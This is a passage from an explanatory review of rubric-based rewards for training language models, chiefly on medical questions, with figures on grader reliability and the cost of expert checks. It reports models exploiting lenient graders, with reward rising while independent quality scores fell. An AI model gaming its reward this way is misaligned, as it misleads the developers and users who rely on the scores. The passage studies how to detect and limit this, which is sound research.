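To measure the problem, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had received credit for a criterion during training. They had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied the criterion but keep general remarks, then scored the answers again. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of the answers it had credited before, and GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8%. These figures may be somewhat too high if GPT-5.5 sometimes left in part of the required content. But they suggest that both graders relied largely on an answer's topic and often failed to check whether it met the criterion.

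Fan and Yoon also used each of these graders to train a model on HealthBench conversations. The reward rose during training, while scores from a panel of three stronger models fell. Physicians had written the criteria, so good criteria are not enough if the grader applies them badly.

Under the proposed fix, the grader gives each criterion three scores: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required information or action is present, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. Between stages of training, a model rewrites vague criteria, for example changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". The new wording replaces the old only if it brings the grader's verdicts closer to a reference panel's and a separate review finds the meaning unchanged. Criteria that the model being trained often fails are given more weight.

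One of the tests, PubMedQA, asks yes, no or maybe questions about medical research, and human experts labelled the correct answers. On this test, MetaRubric raised accuracy by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points over the basic training method, depending on the model, but it beat the best of the other training methods without the repair by only 0.2 to 1.8 points. Each version had a single training run, so differences that small could be due to chance. GPT-5.5 judged the open-ended medical answers, where the problem matters most.

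### Rubrics by people and by models

A language model's criteria cost much less than an expert's. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much worse the model's criteria are, using 1,147 pairs of answers in chat, coding, science, instruction following and safety. They chose pairs that are easy to misjudge, such as those where the worse answer is much longer or better formatted. For each pair, two annotators separately wrote criteria without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer combined their lists.

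Model graders that wrote their own rubrics picked the better answer about 58% of the time. Human-written rubrics raised their accuracy by 27 percentage points. The models were good at checking explicit instructions but tended to miss unstated requirements. For instance, a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks and accessible routes even if nobody asks for them.

The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary answers, since Zhang and colleagues picked difficult pairs. Their test also didn't cover medicine or law. In medicine, *RubricRAG* (2026) found that models' rubrics lacked the detailed clinical criteria in human-written ones. Showing a model human-written rubrics for similar questions, or fine-tuning it on such rubrics, made its rubrics more like the human-written ones. Experts' work on some questions can therefore improve the rubrics for others, although the study mainly measured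 similarity, and a similar rubric may still miss the decisive point.

Combining criteria from several models can remove some bad ones. In *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026), three models each wrote 20 to 30 criteria for a medical question, and a fourth kept only those that all three had proposed. Two medical experts then rated criteria for 17 questions without knowing their source. Both judged 135 of the 136 combined criteria (99.3%) clinically relevant, compared with 86–87% of those written by one model.

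This comparison doesn't show that the combined criteria were as good as a physician's, because the study included no criteria written by physicians. A set of criteria can all be relevant and still omit something more important. Requiring all three models to agree can add to these omissions, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, because it removes any useful criterion that only one or two of the models generated. The models may also all make the same mistake.

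Training on the same 5,166 prompts with the combined criteria produced a model that scored 32.7 on HealthBench's hardest questions, compared with 23.6 to 26.0 for models trained with one generator's criteria. GPT-4.1, not physicians, graded the answers. But the combined criteria also lowered the model's score on a test of following instructions from 87 to 45, whereas scores stayed above 80 with one generator's criteria.

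Zhu and colleagues then replaced yes-or-no scoring, which treats an answer that leaves out a dose the same as one that gives the wrong dose. Their version gives +1 for correct content, 0 for missing content and −1 for wrong content, which raised the medical score to 36.4. They also had another model compare answers in pairs when all eight answers to a question had the same reward. This raised the score to 39.0 and brought instruction following back up to 75. Each of these figures comes from one training run.

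Checking all 49,046 question-specific criteria at two minutes each would take an expert about 1,600 hours and cost about $210,000. At that speed, the two experts' ratings would have taken about 18 hours. ClinAlign got better results with doctor-edited rubrics, which suggests that some additional checking would be worthwhile.

### A hundred expert-graded examples

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, October 2026), a study from the investment company Vanguard, used much less expert time. It trained a small model to rewrite users' questions so that a search system would find better documents. In finance, judging a rewrite can require knowledge of regulations and of a company's own terms.

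Experts graded about 100 rewrites of questions as search queries from zero to two and explained their grades. The team turned the explanations into a rubric with four criteria: keeping the meaning of the question (35% of the score), keeping important names and other details (25%), being specific (25%), and being a clean search query (15%). Before using the rubric, the team compared its scores with the experts' grades. During training, a model graded new rewrites with the rubric, and the reward combined this grade with an automatic measure of whether the search had found the answer.

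The training set had about 79,000 questions with eight rewrites each, or about 632,000 rewrites in total. Each expert-graded example therefore supported over 6,000 machine-graded ones.

| Method | Answer found in the top three results |
|---|---|
| Original question, no rewriting | 71.9% |
| Trained on whether the search succeeded | 68.0% |
| Trained on a more detailed search score | 71.9% |
| Trained on the search score and the experts' rubric | 73.6–74.0% |

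A simple success-or-failure reward gave all eight rewrites the same score for more than 93% of questions, so the model had little to learn from. With the detailed search score, this share fell to about 59%, but searching with the trained model's rewrites still didn't find more answers than searching with the original questions. Adding the rubric improved the search results by about two percentage points, and two models not used in training also rated the answers built from those results slightly higher.

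Although the paper is about finance, the experiment used Natural Questions, a set of general search-engine questions. It therefore doesn't test whether 100 examples can capture specialist financial judgement. Bansal and colleagues also didn't compare the experts' rubric with one that a language model wrote alone. A model could probably have suggested these four criteria, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement depended on the experts.

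### How far a few expert hours can go

Experts' judgement goes furthest when the same criteria apply to many questions. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* added one fixed criterion to every medical rubric: the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the user. With the usual reward, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as regrouping the whole rubric did. With ProRubric, appropriateness rose to 43.1. Some improvement was to be expected, because the criterion was close to what the physicians' test measured. But an expert could write such a criterion in minutes, and it would apply to thousands of questions.

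A fixed rubric becomes less useful as the model learns to satisfy it. In Zhu and colleagues' training, the share of groups in which all eight answers received the same reward rose from 2.8% in the first pass through the data to 7.7% in the third, when 85% of those ties were at full marks. Answers tied at full marks could still differ in quality, but the model could no longer learn from the rubric which ones were better.

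Criteria may therefore need to change along with the model's mistakes. When Fan and Yoon trained a new model on MetaRubric's final criteria and kept them fixed, it scored 9.0 for accuracy on HealthBench's hardest questions. A model whose criteria changed during training scored 13.0, and one trained in the ordinary way scored 10.6. These were single runs, and the model with changing criteria had other advantages. If the pattern holds, developers would do better to spread expert hours across training than to use them all on a rubric at the start.

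Developers can also optimize less heavily against the rubric. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, fine-tuning the smaller model on the best of six answers, as ranked by a rubric, raised appropriateness from 54.1 to 66.3, while coverage rose about as much as it did with ProRubric. Choosing from six answers gives a model far less opportunity to exploit a rubric than hundreds of rounds of reinforcement learning do. However, the fine-tuned model got worse at a test of difficult science questions.

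Expert time is especially valuable for criteria and checks that the developer keeps out of training. When the researchers repeated the medical run and tested the model along the way, appropriateness had fallen from 55.8 to 35.9 after 50 of the 300 steps. A developer who looked only at the reward would have missed this, but a few physicians could have caught it by marking 50 answers from before training and 50 from after as pass or fail. A drop in the pass rate from 54% to 26%, for example, would rarely occur by chance. At three minutes per answer, the check would take five hours and cost $650.

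Detecting a three-point drop would take at least 2,200 answers from each version, or 220 hours and about $29,000, and more if the physicians often disagree. A few hours of expert work can therefore show that training has made a model much worse, but not that it has made the model slightly better.
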